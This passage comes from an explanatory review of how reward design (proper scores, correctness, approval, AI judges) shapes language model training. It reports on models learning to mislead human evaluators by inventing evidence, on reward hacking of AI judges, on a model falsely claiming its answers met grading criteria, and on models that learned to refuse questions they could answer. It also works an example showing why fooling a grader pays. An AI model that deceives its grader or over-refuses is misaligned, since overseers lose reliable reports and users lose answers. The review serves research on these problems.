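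Training that rewards calibration alone can create similar incentives for language models. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) analyses a reward that depends on how much a model's repeated answers agree. This reward favours responses that are all different and mostly wrong while few answers are right, then favours giving the same answer every time once nearly all are right. It does not directly reward replacing a wrong answer with a right one at either stage, so the paper adds a correctness reward.

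### Persuading the grader

A proper score does not protect against answers that fool the grader, because it rewards confidence that matches the grader's verdict rather than the truth. If the grader will mark an answer correct with probability m, stating a confidence of m earns m² on average under correctness plus Brier.

Suppose a model can give either a plain answer with an 80% chance of being right, which the grader would mark accurately, or a false answer with invented evidence that fools the grader 95% of the time. If the model states 80% confidence in the plain answer and 95% in the false one, their expected rewards under the combined reward are 0.64 and 0.90, and the model will look perfectly calibrated in the grader's records. Under correctness alone, the expected rewards are 0.80 and 0.95. Deceiving the grader therefore gains 0.26 under the combined reward, compared with 0.15 under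 correctness alone. For answers that the grader already tends to accept, adding the Brier term increases the gain from persuasion.

A wrong mark also penalizes honest doubt. Suppose one answerer gives a false claim 95% confidence and another gives it 10%. Their Brier losses should be 0.90 and 0.01, but if the grader marks the claim correct, they become 0.0025 and 0.81. By a formula from Feng and colleagues, the difference between the two losses shifts by twice the gap in confidence times the grading error, which here is 2 × 0.85 × 1 = 1.7.

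Models do learn to convince people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using models of human judgement, and the second for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked code. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

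Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. Although nobody had asked either model to mislead, the question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programming model wrote partly wrong code that was harder to read and passed the tests people thought of.

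AI judges have the same weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Giving the judge the right answer may not prevent this. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the correct answer to each school mathematics problem, and its scores still climbed sharply after accuracy had peaked.

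*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a crude trick in which a model increasingly claimed that its response met the grading criteria, even when the response lacked the derivation the question asked for. The judge could still give it a high score.

Better graders reduce exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76–82% of judgements, with a strong one that agreed on 92%. Under the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The strong grader narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for an answer key, and it no longer collapsed with further training. But without a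 word limit, the critic learned to fool the judge by writing at length.

Individual grading errors matter less than patterns of errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which a model earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone.

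Errors about a whole kind of question spread much further. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model then refused to answer 98% of the other questions of this kind that it had been able to answer, although it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Style also spread. Training with a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A model could likewise carry a persuasive style from one question to the next.

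### Which objectives have researchers compared directly?

The most direct comparisons each cover only part of the three-way question of how proper scores, accuracy and approval compare. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models on five proper scores, using real events that had already resolved.

| Comparison | Rewards | What it measured |
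|---|---|---|
| *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* | Correctness, proper scores, and both together | Accuracy and calibration |
| Turtel and colleagues | Five proper scores | Accuracy and calibration of forecasts |
| Kenton and colleagues | An AI judge, a judge with a critic, and an answer key | Accuracy, and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth |
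| Yue and Vance | An answer key, AI judges, and agreement with the model's own earlier answers | Right answers, wrong answers and refusals |

The first comparison gives the clearest support for proper scores over correctness alone, because the sound combinations mostly kept accuracy and reduced overconfidence. But it did not include an approval reward. The experiments with judges show what happens when a model can sway its grader, but none of those models was rewarded with a proper score for its stated confidence. The AI judges also judged whether answers were correct, which is narrower than how much a person likes them. So the claim that proper scores resist exploitation better than approval rests on combining separate experiments with the theory.

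### Is a narrower target enough?

One reply is that developers don't have to solve the problem of persuasion for every question. They can train on questions that an event or an answer key settles, where persuasive writing doesn't improve the score as long as the model can't influence the event or the key. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that, if true labels existed, a developer would use them instead of a judge.

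For some tasks, rewarding correctness alone may be enough. A program that checks formal proofs rejects a false proof however confidently the model presents it, so a wrong guess wastes little more than computing time. A user who asks for a date or a diagnosis has no such check and needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, so a proper score is still useful for those questions.

When outcomes are objective, the choice among proper scores has only minor effects. Of the five models Turtel and colleagues compared, the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Overall accuracy differed less among the five models.

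Proper scores require true labels, which don't exist for much of what people want from an AI. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgements among the tasks without them. For those tasks, a developer still has to rely on a grader that a model might learn to persuade.
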